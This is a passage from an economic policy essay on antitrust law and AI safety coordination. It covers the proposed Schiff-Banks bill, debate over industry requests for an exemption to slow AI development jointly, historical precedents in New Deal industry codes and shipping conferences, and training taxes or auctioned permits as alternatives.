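In July 2026 Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, proposed the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act. The bill would give an affirmative defence to AI developers that work together in good faith, but only on certain security risks (Senator Schiff's office, *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act One Pager*, 2026). A company with an affirmative defence can still be taken to court, where it must prove that it meets the conditions.

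The text of the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (Senator Schiff's office, 2026) covers theft and copying of models by hostile countries, help with biological and other weapons, and serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The Reporter's *Sen. Banks introduce bill to help American AI companies combat Chinese espionage* also lists loss of control over advanced AI systems.

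PolicyRisk's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* might protect some joint delays. Companies could coordinate limited delays or restrictions to deal with a listed risk if they gave the Justice Department written notice. Courts could order them to stop if the delays or restrictions harmed competition. A pause after a model failed a biological weapons safety test would fit these terms much better than a general slowdown.

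One provision would shield the material that companies send to the department from public disclosure. This would keep details of attacks from people who could misuse them, but it could also keep customers and rivals from learning that a delay was joint. Congress could require companies to publish the existence and length of any delay while the technical details stayed secret. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety As Industry Faces Pressure* cites a Bloomberg report that lawmakers had added the proposal to the annual defence bill.

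A binding law would avoid the problem of conspiracy altogether. The main candidate in the House of Representatives is the FRONTIER Act. According to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), it would require frontier developers to plan for severe risks, report safety incidents and accept outside review. Those duties would apply even to rivals that refuse to join a voluntary agreement, but they wouldn't slow anyone down much. A law that imposed Amodei's 60 to 90 day wait would slow developers down more. It would also be worse for customers than a private agreement with the same wait if it covered rivals that wouldn't otherwise have waited.

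### Who wants an exemption

In September Amodei asked the US government for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". By October the request seemed to have grown. Koenig (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that AI companies had approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption that would let them slow development together.

Altman, by contrast, said that OpenAI need not wait for an exemption, and the company's policy chief, Chris Lehane, saw no need for a waiver to cover its safety talks with Anthropic and Google. Miller agrees that companies can do more joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests.

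Ferguson, speaking for himself and not for the FTC, said that companies asking for regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time set off "all of my alarm bells", according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. He thinks the regulation would keep newcomers out and the exemption would let established firms stop competing. Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the smaller AI company Cohere, also objected to letting a few companies with similar commercial interests write the rules behind a waiver.

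Other current and former officials were milder, as Mondaq reports. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, thinks existing law leaves room for safety work and offered to meet with any frontier lab that had a concern. He mentioned the 2014 statement, and the department was reportedly considering new guidance. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the division under President Biden, argued that companies don't need to coordinate to make safe products, and that genuine cooperation on safety and security is already legal. Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC then, said that existing laws deal with dangerous and unvetted products and contain no exception for AI.

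Most of the antitrust experts who responded to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) in November also opposed an exemption, but many wanted guidance or quick answers to requests for advance review. One warned that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another said that agencies can change bad guidance more easily than Congress can change a bad law. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for an exemption a ruse but still see a place for properly structured safety talks.

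The best argument for some protection is that companies may avoid even lawful cooperation because they fear a long court case. Just Security argues that this fear has kept American developers from working together against distillation, or training a model on another model's answers. It concedes that commercial and personal rivalries may also limit cooperation on AI risks.

The two sides are partly arguing about different things. Kanter and Lehane are probably right that companies can talk about safety and share technical warnings without an exemption. But a joint slowdown could still be illegal, so a company that wants one has good reason to ask for protection first. That request also deserves the most suspicion, because granting it would let competitors agree to offer their customers less.

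### What earlier exemptions did

The largest American experiment with antitrust exemptions was the National Industrial Recovery Act of June 1933. It let each industry write a "code of fair competition", which became law once the president approved it. Companies had to pay minimum wages and shorten working hours. In return, they could cooperate in ways that antitrust law would normally forbid. More than 500 industries got codes, many of which set minimum prices or banned sales below cost. The cotton code limited how many hours a week mills could run their machines. Trade associations usually had a large part in running the codes.

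The government wanted higher wages and an end to the Depression, but the codes also gave companies a way to produce less and charge more. Industrial production rose by more than half between March and July 1933, then fell by roughly a fifth by November, as the codes came into force. It also fell because many companies had rushed to produce goods before wages went up. Jason Taylor (2002) studied the codes industry by industry in *The Output Effects of Government Sponsored Cartels During the New Deal* and concluded that they reduced output. Harold Cole and Lee Ohanian (2004) estimated that New Deal cartel and labour policies together explain about 60% of the gap between actual output and its long-run trend in the later 1930s, but many economists think their model gives too little weight to weak demand.

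Companies began to ignore the National Industrial Recovery Act's codes in 1934, and the Supreme Court struck the law down in May 1935. The codes are a worrying precedent for AI because they so easily combined a public purpose with a private one. A code for pacing AI development would repeat this mistake if it also covered prices or customers. Limiting it to dangerous training runs would give companies fewer ways to exploit it.

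Exemptions can also last a long time. Since the nineteenth century, shipping lines have formed "conferences", which fix freight rates and often divide up sailings on a route. The US Shipping Act of 1916 exempted them from antitrust law if a regulator approved their agreements, partly because Congress wanted reliable services. Its safeguards included a ban on "fighting ships", which conferences sent to undercut a newcomer until it gave up. Later US rules also required conferences to admit any qualified line and publish their rates.

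Publishing the rates let customers see what they would pay, but it also let each shipping line check whether the others were keeping to the agreed price. In 1998 Congress allowed lines to sign confidential contracts with their customers, and the conferences lost much of their influence on American routes. AI developers should therefore publish the terms of a safety limit but never the prices they charge particular customers.

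Carsten Fink, Aaditya Mattoo and Ileana Neagu (2002) estimated in *Trade in International Maritime Services* that freight prices to the United States would fall by a third if governments removed restrictive trade policies and shipping lines ended their private agreements. They found that the agreements affected prices more than the policies did. The European Union abolished its competition-law exemption for shipping conferences, which are agreements among lines, in 2008. The American exemption still exists more than a century after Congress created it.

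Since 1984, agreements between shipping lines have normally taken effect about 45 days after they are filed, and the regulator has to go to court to stop one for harming competition. The Schiff-Banks bill also combines notice with court orders. This arrangement is quick, which matters in an emergency, but it relies on an official being willing to sue to protect the public. An exemption for AI would be safer if each delay ended automatically after, say, 60 days and companies had to justify a longer one.

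### Taxes and auctioned permits

A government could slow AI development without letting developers keep the extra profit from spending less. In the earlier contest, four developers each spent 18.75 competing for a prize of 100 and expected a profit of 6.25. An agreement to halve their spending raised each developer's expected profit to about 15.6.

If the government instead charges a dollar of tax for every dollar spent on training, each developer maximizes its profit by spending 9.375, the same amount as under the agreement. It also pays 9.375 in tax, so its profit stays at 6.25. The government collects 37.5 in total, exactly what the four developers would have gained from their agreement. Developers also have less reason to cheat, because one that openly spends more than 9.375 pays more tax and lowers its profit.

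Auctioned permits can do the same. The government offers permits for 37.5 units of training, and developers need one permit per unit. If the developers bid against one another, the price settles at one per permit and the government again collects 37.5. If the government instead gives the permits away according to past spending, the developers keep that money, much as Japanese car makers kept what a tariff would have raised.

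Permits would limit spending more reliably than a tax if the race became more valuable. If the prize doubled to 200, each developer would go back to spending 18.75 despite the tax. The permits would still limit total spending to 37.5, and only their price would rise.

In an auction with four bidders, the companies could agree to bid low, or the richest could buy extra permits to keep a rival from training. To discourage this, the government could set a minimum price and limit how many permits one company may hold. It could also let newcomers pay later, because a small developer with a good idea may not have the cash to outbid Google.

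Deciding what to charge for is harder. Computing power is relatively easy to measure, but a charge on it, like a cap, rewards developers for getting more capability out of each chip. A charge on all research spending would discourage safety work too. If the government exempted safety work, developers would label as much of their research as possible "safety", and some of it would be hard to classify even in good faith.

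Developers might also train their models abroad, and foreign rivals wouldn't pay unless their own governments joined in. The United States could charge for access to its market as well, but it couldn't easily collect from the publisher of a free open-weight model. Customers would still wait longer for better models, though the government could use the revenue to compensate them or fund safety research.
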